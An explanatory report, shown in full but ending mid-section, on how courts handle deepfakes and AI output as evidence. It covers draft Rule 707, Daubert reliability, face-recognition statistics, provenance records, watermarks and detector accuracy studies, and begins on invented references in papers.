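One case the researchers traced shows how a fake can escape notice in court records. In *United States v. Hernandez*, a federal case in western Texas, an informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The government gave no reason when it later asked the court to dismiss that person's case, and the record contained no ruling on whether the evidence was authentic. The truth came out in open court only in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. The survey report does not say whether the informant used AI.

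The draft rule could not have prevented that indictment. A federal grand jury decides whether to indict after hearing only the prosecution's side, and the rules on authentication do not apply to its proceedings. The accused had no chance to challenge the recording before being indicted.

Emergency orders in state courts have a similar weakness. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, create a threatening message and take it to any courthouse in the country to get a restraining order, and that judges would sign it "every single time". A rule that applies only after the opponent presents evidence doesn't help when the judge hears from only one side. Erica Yew, a California judge, believes that fake or altered evidence is much more common than publicly reported, and knows of no central register where courts can record it.

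Members of the committee disagreed about whether to act before more cases appear. Some argued that judges have always dealt with forgeries, that offering a deepfake is already a crime, and that real examples would lead to a better rule. Others opposed waiting because federal rules take years to adopt. According to Furman, even a draft published in the summer of 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028.

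In May the committee chose to wait and consult technologists and trial lawyers at its October 2026 meeting. Furman expected this to add another year, which would move the earliest date to December 2029. The committee wants to keep the wording ready in case deepfakes become a more frequent problem.

State courts do not have to wait for a federal rule. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published a short guide for judges who suspect that evidence is fake. It suggests asking where the item came from, who has had access to it, whether anyone has altered it, and what other evidence supports it. A judge who asked these questions in Dana's case might learn that a third person had sent her the voicemail as a file, and that nobody had looked at that person's phone.

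## What must AI output prove before a court will hear it?

When a party openly offers AI output as evidence, the dispute is usually about reliability, not authenticity. In his May 2026 report, Furman treats this as a separate problem from deepfakes. One of his examples is a program that measures how similar two works of art are. Such a program may be unreliable for reasons hidden in its internal workings, and nobody can cross-examine it.

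### A genuine match that may be wrong

Suppose a security camera films a burglar. A police officer uploads a still to a face-recognition program, which compares it with one million driver's licence photos and returns a single match, a man called Marcus. The prosecutors want the officer to show the result to the jury. She ran the program herself, so she can truthfully say that the printout is genuine, but she does not know how the program works or how often it is wrong.

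Even a very accurate program can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the burglar's photo is in the database, and that the program always recognises him if it is but wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. If a search produces a single match, either the burglar is in the database and there was no false match, or he isn't and there was one. A search of a million photos produces one false match on average, so the chances of none and of exactly one are about the same (37% each). There is therefore only a 50% chance that Marcus is the burglar.

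A jury that heard only about the one-in-a-million error rate might think Marcus was almost certainly guilty. His lawyer could get an expert to explain the mistake under cross-examination, but the officer would not know how to explain it.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Before a human expert testifies in federal court, the judge must check the testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment wrote the more-likely-than-not standard into the rule because, as Furman explains, many courts had been treating these conditions as matters for the jury to weigh.

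To judge whether a method is reliable, courts start with the factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The table applies them to the program that picked out Marcus.

| *Daubert* factor | Question about the face-recognition program |
|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone tried it on photos of people whose identity they already knew? |
| Peer review | Have outside researchers examined and published the results? |
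| Error rate | How often does it match strangers, and how often does it miss the right person? |
| Standards | Are there rules about image quality and about how high a score counts as a match? |
| Acceptance | Do specialists in comparing faces rely on it? |

A method can pass without meeting all of the factors. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that judges must also check the reliability of expert testimony based on technical skill or experience rather than science. Outsiders may struggle to answer the questions about a commercial AI system's testing and error rates unless the developer lets them use the system.

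### An AI-enhanced video in Washington state

A murder case near Seattle, *State of Washington v. Puloka*, shows how a court can deal with AI output when someone does testify as an expert. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with killing three people in a 2021 shooting outside a bar, and he claimed self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a phone video of the shooting that a filmmaker had sharpened with commercial AI software.

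The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the phone's original recording, so the software had filled in roughly 15 of every 16 with predictions. The filmmaker had no training in forensic video analysis and did not know what material the developer had used to train the software. A forensic video analyst testified for the prosecution that the software had created false detail.

In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version. Under Washington's test, which is older than *Daubert*, the relevant scientific community must generally accept a method, and the defence had not shown that forensic video analysts accepted the enhancement method. The judge also expected the video to confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial about how the software worked.

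Both sides agreed that the enhanced video came from a real recording and that AI had altered it, so a test of authenticity alone would have missed the problem. The prosecution could also question the filmmaker, and his inability to explain the software counted against the video. If a bystander had instead testified that the enhanced video matched what she saw, the defence might have avoided some of those questions.

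### When nobody testifies as an expert

Rule 702 regulates what witnesses say, but the officer in Marcus's case offers no opinion. Furman writes that the rule is "not clearly applicable" when a witness, like this officer, has merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program. A party might even offer the output with a technician's certificate and no witness. The rule against hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside court, probably does not help either. It is meant to let the other side cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

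Under the existing Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that it "produces an accurate result". But because this is an authentication rule, the low threshold from the voicemail example applies. A judge who thinks the program probably isn't accurate may still have to admit the match, unless another rule excludes it.

Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9). He argues that the neighbouring rules explain how to authenticate a particular letter, recording or picture, while this one sets a test for a machine that can produce any number of them. Capra agrees that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability, but he is reluctant to repeal it because parties may need it for readings from simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

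*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, reports a search for federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. The search found only 19, 12 in civil cases and seven in criminal ones. Almost all concerned computers, phones, GPS units and similar devices, and none concerned a scale or a blood pressure machine.

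Only two of the 19 opinions involved a party that had used the rule to authenticate its evidence. In ten of the other 17, the court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible anyway. Thirteen of the 19 also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge, which could often replace the rule. The essay concludes that repealing the rule might cause little disruption. This is plausible, but written opinions undercount routine use, because judges have no dispute over authenticity to address when both sides accept a reading as authentic.

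The opinions also show the confusion between authenticity and accuracy that bothers Imwinkelried. In a case about missing mail, the Eighth Circuit considered whether a witness had shown that an Apple AirTag was accurate before deciding whether the tracking data was authentic. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. The confusion made authentication harder in these cases, but it could make AI output easier to admit if a court decides that output meeting the low authentication threshold must also be reliable.

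### Two versions of Rule 707

The federal evidence committee tried to close this gap with a new rule. According to Furman, it did not amend Rule 702 because that rule had just changed in 2023, and because a provision about machines would have been out of place in a rule that applies to experts of every kind.

The committee published the first version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Under that version, a court could admit "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. This requirement applied if the same content "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness", but not to "the output of simple scientific instruments". The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 after reading the comments.

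| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | "A product of artificial intelligence" |
| Conditions for admission | A reference to the four conditions in Rule 702 | The same four conditions, written out |
| Expert to explain the system | Not expressly required | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice to the other side | Not mentioned | Required |
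| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof |
| Definition of the technology | None | Taken from a 2020 federal statute |

Both versions apply only where a human witness would need expertise to reach the same conclusion. Neither would cover the time printed on a till receipt, because anyone can read it out. Deciding from a blurred picture whether two faces belong to the same person takes expertise.

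The new definition covers a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Face recognition fits because the program predicts whether two photos show the same person. The wording is broad enough that a thermostat arguably fits too. The redraft drops the exemption for simple instruments, so courts would have to exempt them by finding that they fall outside the definition or that reading them takes no expertise.

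According to the committee's note, the expert has to satisfy the judge before trial, but the party can then show the AI output to the jury without calling the expert again. This is why the redraft's title refers to AI evidence "Presented at Trial Without an Expert", even though the redraft requires one.

The jury may therefore never hear anyone answer questions about the system. The committee acknowledges this concern in its note and suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The opposing party can also call its own expert or show that the system has given inconsistent answers. The judge's instruction may be the main protection for a party that cannot afford an expert.

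### The match under the redraft

Under the redraft, the prosecutors would have to tell Marcus's lawyers about the match early enough for them to prepare a response. The prosecutors would also need an expert, perhaps an engineer from the company that makes the program. The officer's testimony that she followed the instructions would not be enough.

The judge would then look at how the developers had trained and tested the program. The committee's note suggests asking whether the training data represents the relevant population. It may not if the program learned mostly from photos of young people and Marcus is 70. The note also suggests asking whether anyone has tested the program in similar circumstances, since a low error rate on well-lit passport photos is poor evidence of how accurate the program is on a blurred still from a camera near the ceiling.

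The note also recommends checking what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the result, and whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system. Marcus's side should get about as much information as it would about a human expert's conclusion. Under the fourth condition, the judge should also ask how many photos the program searched, because the same error rate means something very different in a search of one million photos than in a comparison of two.

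The engineer may be unable to explain why the program chose Marcus. According to the note, a judge should usually exclude output that nobody can explain. But the prosecutors could overcome this objection if an expert described how the developers trained the system and they showed, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Even the developers of most modern AI systems can't trace how the system reached a particular answer, so in practice the judge would probably decide based on tests of its accuracy.

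Rule 707 would not cover every use of the match. The police might treat it as a lead and show Marcus's photo to an eyewitness, who might then pick him out. Prosecutors could rely on the eyewitness and never offer the match as evidence, even though it was the only reason the police had suspected Marcus.

### The arguments over the rule

The Justice Department cast the committee's only vote against publishing the first version of Rule 707. The committee was not sure the rule was needed, and Furman writes that publishing it created no presumption in favour of adopting it. The public response was large for a technical rule, with two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the May agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

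Most commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, preferred "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording would separate a phone's call log from a program's opinion about who made the calls. The committee instead chose "artificial intelligence", which narrows the rule. Unlike Roth's wording, this may require courts to decide whether an older statistical program counts as AI, even though its conclusions can be just as wrong.

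A few commenters thought the committee should wait because there was no problem to solve yet. The question came up again before the October meeting, when Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether either of the AI drafts was necessary and how the committee could make them workable for litigants and companies. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said there was already a problem because parties were offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

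Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to justify a rule. The delay will show this only partly, because most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and a defendant who pleads guilty after hearing about a face match never asks a judge to rule on it. A lack of rulings is therefore weaker evidence that the problem is small for criminal cases than for civil ones.

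Critics also worried that the rule would give parties a way around experts. The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise, supports the rule's goals but argues in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. It called the rule "not ready for primetime". Parties could indeed read a rule about offering AI output without an expert as permission to leave the expert out.

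In a comment letter quoted by Law360, Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this." She is right that the existing rules leave this gap, but a written procedure could still make the practice more common. The redraft addresses the objection better because it ordinarily requires an expert. The committee's note adds that the conditions usually cannot be met without one.

Some commenters wanted to require an expert in every case. Others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that future AI systems might be able to validate themselves, which would make the requirement obsolete. The committee compromised by allowing other proof in exceptional cases. The expert requirement applies to both sides, so a poor defendant would also have to find an expert before using AI output that pointed to someone else.

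Finally, some commenters wanted Rule 707 to have its own standards. In testimony for the January 15 hearing, published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness objected that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" for machines and algorithms. The witness thought it worth taking more time to write standards for machines.

The committee kept the four conditions and wrote them into the redraft. Furman points out that separate standards would subject the same AI output to different rules depending on whether an expert testified. A party could then choose the easier route. The more specific questions about training data and testing are in the note, where they can guide judges without binding them.

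### The Boston meeting and the current position

In May 2026 the committee decided that the redraft differed too much from the first version to go forward without another round of public comment. It chose to consult outside experts first, in October, as with the deepfake draft.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the committee opened its 15 October 2026 meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not expect that a scientific method for detecting AI-generated images would ever exist. The other speakers included Devin Norder of Meta, a forensic expert witness, and researchers from Dartmouth, Northwestern and NIST, the US standards agency.

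Capra had prepared a new version of the deepfake draft for the meeting. He proposed adding a list of facts that could help a party show that an item may be a deepfake, such as inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and the proponent's known use of generative AI tools. The list would make the draft's first step easier to apply. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight items concern what someone can see or hear in the recording.

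It is unclear whether the committee voted on Rule 707 in Boston. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the effort to write rules for AI, which is short of a formal decision to end it. The article mentions concerns that the rules would burden litigators, that rulemaking is slower than the technology, and that AI is hard to define.

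A fuller account may come soon. On 1 December 2025, Furman reported on the previous autumn's meeting ahead of a January meeting of the parent committee, which must approve any draft before publication. That committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

Rule 707 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. A few more months of study would not necessarily delay it. The committee approved the first version in May 2025 and published it that August, so it could approve a new draft in spring 2027 and still publish it that summer. A longer pause would delay the rule by at least a year.

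Ontario may have rules sooner. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November 2026.

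## Can technical methods show that a recording is real or fake?

A party who calls a recording fake, or who has to show that it is genuine, needs evidence about the file itself. Hashes, provenance records, watermarks and detectors can each provide some of that evidence, but none of them alone would settle a dispute like the one over the voicemail in which Paul seems to tell Dana that he took $40,000.

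### Hashes and the chain of custody

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the slightest change to the file gives a different one. If the algorithm is sound, nobody can in practice create a second file with the same hash.

Suppose an examiner copies the voicemail from Dana's phone on 3 March, computes the copy's hash and writes it in a signed report. In November, anyone can compute the hash of the file the jury is about to hear. If the hashes match, that file is identical to the examiner's copy. The chain of custody, a log of everyone who has held the phone or the file, connects that copy to Dana.

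A matching hash proves nothing about what happened to the recording before 3 March. If someone cloned Paul's voice in February, the fake's hash will still match. In the New York case about home security clips, more than two years passed before the FBI found the files, and no hash computed afterwards could show whether they had been altered in that time. A mismatch doesn't prove forgery either, since compressing a video in a messaging app also changes its hash.

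### Provenance records

A provenance record can start earlier, at the moment of recording. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body under the Linux Foundation. It calls its records Content Credentials. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), they are meant to show who created a file, whether AI was involved and whether anyone edited it later. For a photo, the process has three steps:

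1. The camera computes a hash of the image, puts it in a record with details such as the time, and signs the record with a secret key stored in the device.
2. An editing program that supports the standard adds a signed entry describing what changed.
3. Verification software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures, and checks that a recognised authority issued the certificates behind them.

A valid record is strong evidence that a particular device or program produced the file and that nobody has changed it since the last signature. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photo of a deepfake on a screen. Someone who stole a signing key could sign fakes with it. Losing a record is much easier than forging one, since a screenshot doesn't carry over the original's record.

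A missing record is therefore much weaker evidence than a valid one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of genuine photos offered in court have a valid record and that 0.1% of fakes do. A judge who initially thinks a photo has a 50% chance of being genuine should raise that to 98% if it has a valid record, but lower it only to 49% if it has none.

The 5% figure is probably too high, although support for the standard has spread. Leica and Nikon began adding it to cameras in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). In July 2025 Sony announced the first camcorder that supports the standard for video (Content Authenticity Initiative, *5,000 members*). Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a record to every photo taken with the built-in camera app, according to Google's *How Pixel and Android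 are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025).

By February 2026, more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, according to C2PA (2026), and TikTok joined the C2PA steering committee in July. But this doesn't show how many recordings carry credentials, and older devices keep producing unsigned files. A recording can also lose its credentials before it reaches court. The software company SoftwareSeni reports in *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* that major platforms now support Content Credentials, but that files lose them when a platform strips metadata during upload.

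The meaning of a missing record also depends on the device. If a witness says that a photo came straight from a Pixel 10's camera app, the lack of a record needs an explanation. But PetaPixel found that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added a record only to photos edited with AI, so an unedited photo from one of those phones had none.

### Watermarks

Unlike a provenance record, which is attached to a file, a watermark is part of the picture or sound. For example, as a generator creates an image, Google's SynthID adds a pattern of changes too small for people to perceive. Software designed to detect the pattern can look for it later.

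Finding a generator's watermark in a file is good evidence that the file passed through that generator. It doesn't show how much the generator changed, since someone may have used it only to brighten a genuine photo. Not finding a watermark proves little, because the forger may have used a generator that doesn't add one, and heavy editing can damage a watermark. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) note in *VendorBench-100* that watermarks and provenance records depend on voluntary adoption and do nothing about the unmarked material already in circulation.

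A watermark helps the party who says a file is fake, and a provenance record usually helps the party who says it is genuine. Many disputed files, probably including Dana's voicemail, will have neither.

### Detectors trained on examples

Detectors don't need the cooperation of whoever made the file. *A Survey of Deep Fake Detection for Trial Courts* (2022) urged courts to use "AI against AI" to get better results when authenticating evidence. To build a detector, developers collect recordings known to be real or fake and train a model to give the fakes higher scores. They choose a threshold, and the software labels anything that scores above it as fake.

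A high score from a detection model means the file resembles the fakes in the training data more than it resembles the genuine recordings. The model may miss a fake from a newer generator, one that someone has compressed or resized, or one in which only a few seconds are false. It may also rely on differences that have nothing to do with fabrication. If most fakes in the training data had been saved with different compression settings from the genuine recordings, the model could do well in tests by recognising the compression. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to shortcuts of this kind.

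*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or uploaded to a checking website in 2024. The best commercial tools correctly classified 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. The audio figure overstates the tools' accuracy because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

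Open-source detectors did far worse on circulating material than on the laboratory data their developers had used. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

Later detectors have caught up on those 2024 fakes. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, 2025) tuned a simple open-source method better and reached 81% accuracy on the images, nearly matching the best commercial tool. Miyachi and Uys (*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, 2026) tested a product from their own company, BitMind, and it slightly beat the best commercial AUC on the videos.

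But the fakes have changed too. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 271 real clips and 2,420 fake ones of people speaking in public. The fakes were made with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. No detector had an AUC above 0.70, and several did no better than guessing.

| Detector | AUC on laboratory data | AUC on harder fakes |
|---|---|---|
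| GenConViT (Chandra and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.63 (videos circulating in 2024) |
| BitMind (Miyachi and Uys) | 0.9985 | 0.82 (the same videos) |
| DFD-FCG (Shykula and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.50 (2025–26 generators) |
| GenD-PE (Shykula and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.70 (2025–26 generators) |

BitMind used a specialised face model for the laboratory test and a general one for the circulating videos, so its two figures are not strictly comparable. The nine detectors in the *DF26* test were all trained on a 2019 collection of face manipulations, and none was a commercial product. Old training data explains part of the failure. When the researchers retrained GenD-PE on clips from one new generator, its AUC rose above 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators but stayed at 0.70 on the fourth. Retraining it on a different generator's clips made it slightly worse on average.

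Regular retraining seems to improve detection. Miyachi and Uys tested three successive versions of BitMind's video model on the same set of recent fakes, and the AUC rose from 0.86 for the November 2025 version to 0.94 for the April 2026 version. The later versions had trained on other material from the same generators, so the test shows how much retraining helps with generators included in the training data, not with new ones.

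A useless detector can also have high accuracy if most of the test items are fake. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos that had circulated on social media. The best commercial tool classified 94% of the images correctly. On the videos, the best of three tools classified 77% correctly, but 81.5% of the videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have been more accurate. Deshmukh and colleagues make the same point with a set of 100 images, 79 of which were fake.

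General-purpose chatbots did surprisingly well in the political test, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest AUC on the videos, at 0.85. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots benefit from web search. Searching could help with a famous politician's speech, which fact-checkers may already have examined, but not with a private voicemail.

### What a detector's result should do to a judge's opinion

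How much a detector's result should affect a judge's belief that a recording is fake depends on how often the detector catches fakes, how often it wrongly flags genuine recordings, and how likely the judge thought a fake was beforehand. Miyachi and Uys report that, on the circulating videos from 2024, BitMind's detector caught 58.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 13.8% of the genuine videos.

Suppose a judge thinks, from the other evidence, that there is a 5% chance that a video is fake, and the detector flags it. By Bayes' rule, the new chance is

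0.05 × 0.582 / (0.05 × 0.582 + 0.95 × 0.138) ≈ 0.18.

Even after the warning, the video is probably genuine. A judge who began at 50% should go up to 81%.

The company can also set a stricter threshold, so that the detector wrongly flags only 1% of genuine videos, but the detector then catches 24% of the fakes. The table shows the chance that the video is fake after each result.

| Result | Judge began at 5% | Judge began at 50% |
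|---|---|---|
| Flagged, normal threshold | 18% | 81% |
| Not flagged, normal threshold | 2.5% | 33% |
| Flagged, strict threshold | 55% | 96% |
| Not flagged, strict threshold | 4% | 44% |

A warning at the strict threshold is strong evidence that a video is fake, but a clean result at that threshold is very weak evidence that it is real. The draft deepfake rule uses a more-likely-than-not standard. Under that standard, a judge who initially saw a 5% chance that the video was fake would still admit it after a warning at the normal threshold, but would exclude it after a warning at the strict threshold.

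All of this assumes that the detector is as accurate on the disputed video as it was in the test. If the fake came from a generator on which the detector does no better than guessing, the judge who began at 5% should stay at 5% whatever the result.

A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested four AI models on photos of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. The set paired 200 real photos with 1,200 AI-generated versions. The models never called a real photo fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best generators. Their errors were strongly correlated, so four models judging a photo real would be little better evidence than one.

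### How well people tell real from fake

When 136 members of the public judged the same photos, they were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only about half the time on images from the two strongest generators. Their errors were only weakly related to the detection models' errors, so Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained human review with software and provenance records.

Studies of fake faces give similar results. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine of them and finds that untrained people often did about as well as guessing when the fakes were good.

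People did somewhat better with video. In the *DF26* study, about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They caught 52.6% of the new fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real clips. They called only 24% of the real clips fake, and guessing "fake" that often at random would have caught only 24% of the fakes. Shykula and colleagues therefore understate the volunteers' performance when they call 52.6% barely above chance. But for one generator, which animated a real clip's first frame, the volunteers caught just 25% of the fakes, about the same share as the real clips they called fake, so they could not tell the two apart. Some detectors did fairly well on those clips, presumably by using traces that people can't see.

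A juror would hear the sound, see a longer recording and know something about the case, all of which might help. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), which used videos with sound, people still missed fakes more often than they mistook genuine videos for fakes. Combining several people's answers tended to catch more fakes but could also produce more false alarms. Jurors also combine their views, but they discuss the evidence first.

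CU Boulder (2025) describes a report in which 20 experts recommend special training for judges and jurors, but the gains may be small. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos from one collection, then showed them the same videos again in a procedure that included corrections. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. Some of that gain may come from remembering the videos, so people might improve even less on new ones.

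Mock-jury research has so far shown more about why jurors trust video evidence than about whether they can detect fakes. In September 2023, researchers in a British project called TRUE showed mock jurors a fictional criminal trial that included a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* reports that the jurors generally accepted such footage as authentic because they trusted the expert witnesses. The video was real, so the exercise can't show whether they would have noticed a fake, but it does suggest that a mistaken expert could seriously mislead a jury.

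### When a voice expert examines a clone

If Dana hired a voice expert, the expert would normally compare the voicemail with a recording known to be of Paul and calculate a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 30 means that the voicemail's features are 30 times more probable if Paul is the speaker than if someone else is. But a good clone is made to reproduce the features of Paul's voice, so it can get a high ratio too.

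Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested this with two of the three people who routinely did such work in the Czech Republic. One examined 20 recordings with the usual tools, knowing that some might be partly or wholly synthetic. The four genuine recordings got ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of four wholly synthetic recordings, made with a 2024 version of the commercial ElevenLabs service, got ratios of 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner flagged neither as possibly synthetic.

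Recordings with only one fake sentence were even harder to detect. The examiner failed to flag three of the four made with ElevenLabs, probably in part because the ratio covers the whole recording and the genuine sentences outweigh the fake one. The examiner flagged all eight fakes, whether complete or partial, made with an older open-source system.

In a separate listening test without tools, the two experts made opposite mistakes. One recognised all 16 genuine Czech sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 sentences in the complete ElevenLabs fakes. The other caught all 16 fake sentences but called 11 of the 16 genuine ones fake. They were rarely confident when they were wrong, which helps if an expert's report states the uncertainty. Two people are too few to show how often experts fail, but the study shows that a competent examiner can support a match between a cloned voice and the person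 it imitates.

### Getting a detector's result into evidence

An expert who relies on a detector's score in an American federal court must satisfy Rule 702, the reliability test for expert testimony. Because the score is itself AI output, the draft Rule 707 would apply similar conditions if no expert testified. As with face recognition, the hardest part is establishing the error rate, which has to come from tests on material similar to the disputed recording.

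Malinka and colleagues propose a procedure for forensic laboratories. The laboratory first checks whether anyone has validated the detector on recordings like the disputed one in language, channel, length and background noise. If not, it makes its own real and fake samples under similar conditions and tests the detector on those. If it can't do that either, it should report that the origin is inconclusive. It should report whether the voice matches and whether it is human as separate findings. The researchers didn't test how well this procedure works. The European forensic institutes' 2015 guidelines on comparing speakers contain no equivalent procedure for finding out whether speech is synthetic.

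Another expert must be able to repeat the test. *86% fake*, an article by the law firm Kennedys, calls reproducibility a fundamental requirement for forensic evidence and says that many deepfake detectors are still relatively untested in court. Detectors also need continual retraining, so the same file may get a different score if the company updates its model between the first test and the trial. A party can avoid this problem only if the company keeps the version used in the first test and lets the other side use it. Published error rates may not help either, because they may not be linked to a named product. Chandra and colleagues' contracts with the companies required them to hide which commercial product got which result.

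No reported ruling seems to have admitted or excluded a deepfake detector's score after a full dispute about its reliability. eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026) reports that the judge in *Burnley v. Valentin* rejected the claim that a voice had been cloned, based on evidence that included two sworn declarations. The California judge who recognised a deepfake in *Mendones* relied on what she saw and on metadata.

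Rulings on other software differ. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the use of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* quotes the court's conclusion that it is "reliable enough to be admissible at trial". Courts can therefore admit results from complicated software. But each new generator can make a detector's past results less relevant, a problem TrueAllele doesn't have because human DNA doesn't change in response to the program.

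The judge in the Wisconsin trial of Kyle Rittenhouse stopped prosecutors from zooming in on a video on an iPad after the defence argued that the zoom function used AI to alter the picture. According to Mitchell, the prosecutors needed an expert to show that it did not, and had none ready. A judge that strict about a zoom function would presumably want at least as much proof about a detector.

Detectors may still influence whether a recording is admitted. Most evidence rules don't bind federal judges when they decide whether to admit evidence, so a judge could consider a detector's score that the jury would never see. Rebecca Delfino's proposed rule would also let a party use an AI-detection analysis to challenge a recording. This could encourage parties to try several detectors and present only the favorable result. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 13.8% of genuine recordings and their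 errors were independent, at least one would flag a genuine recording 52% of the time. Correlated errors would lower that figure, but a judge should still ask how many detectors the party tried and what the others found.

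## How do science, consulting and insurance deal with fabrication without a courtroom opponent?

A judge can ask a party how many detectors it tried, and the opposing party has an interest in the answer. A journal editor or government client usually has no opposing party to help check a document.

Courts rely on five features to defend against fabricated material: an opponent who gains by exposing a falsehood, a source that people can check, an identifiable person who signs, a body that can punish that person, and a neutral decision-maker. The table shows how far other fields share these features.

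| | Courts | Science | Consulting | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who gains | The other party | Usually nobody | Usually nobody | The insurer |
| Source to check | Precedents, but few recordings | Published papers | Published references, but not interviews or internal files | Rarely, for a photo of damage |
| Who signs | Lawyer or litigant | Named authors | The firm | The claimant |
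| Who can punish | The judge and the bar | Journals, conferences, repositories and employers | The client, under the contract | The insurer, and courts for fraud |
| Neutral decision-maker | Judge or jury | Editor | None | None, unless the claimant disputes the decision |

Science mainly lacks an opponent who gains from exposing fabrication. Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference sends it to other researchers in the field for review. These reviewers are usually unpaid and anonymous, so one who finds an invented reference gains neither money nor public credit. Checking references is also tedious. The journal articles sampled in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contain 51 references on average. At two minutes each, looking them all up would take an hour and 42 minutes.

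### How many invented references get into papers

Zhao and colleagues looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review. They searched two large databases for each title, used a language model to remove items that were not academic works, and then tried Google Scholar.

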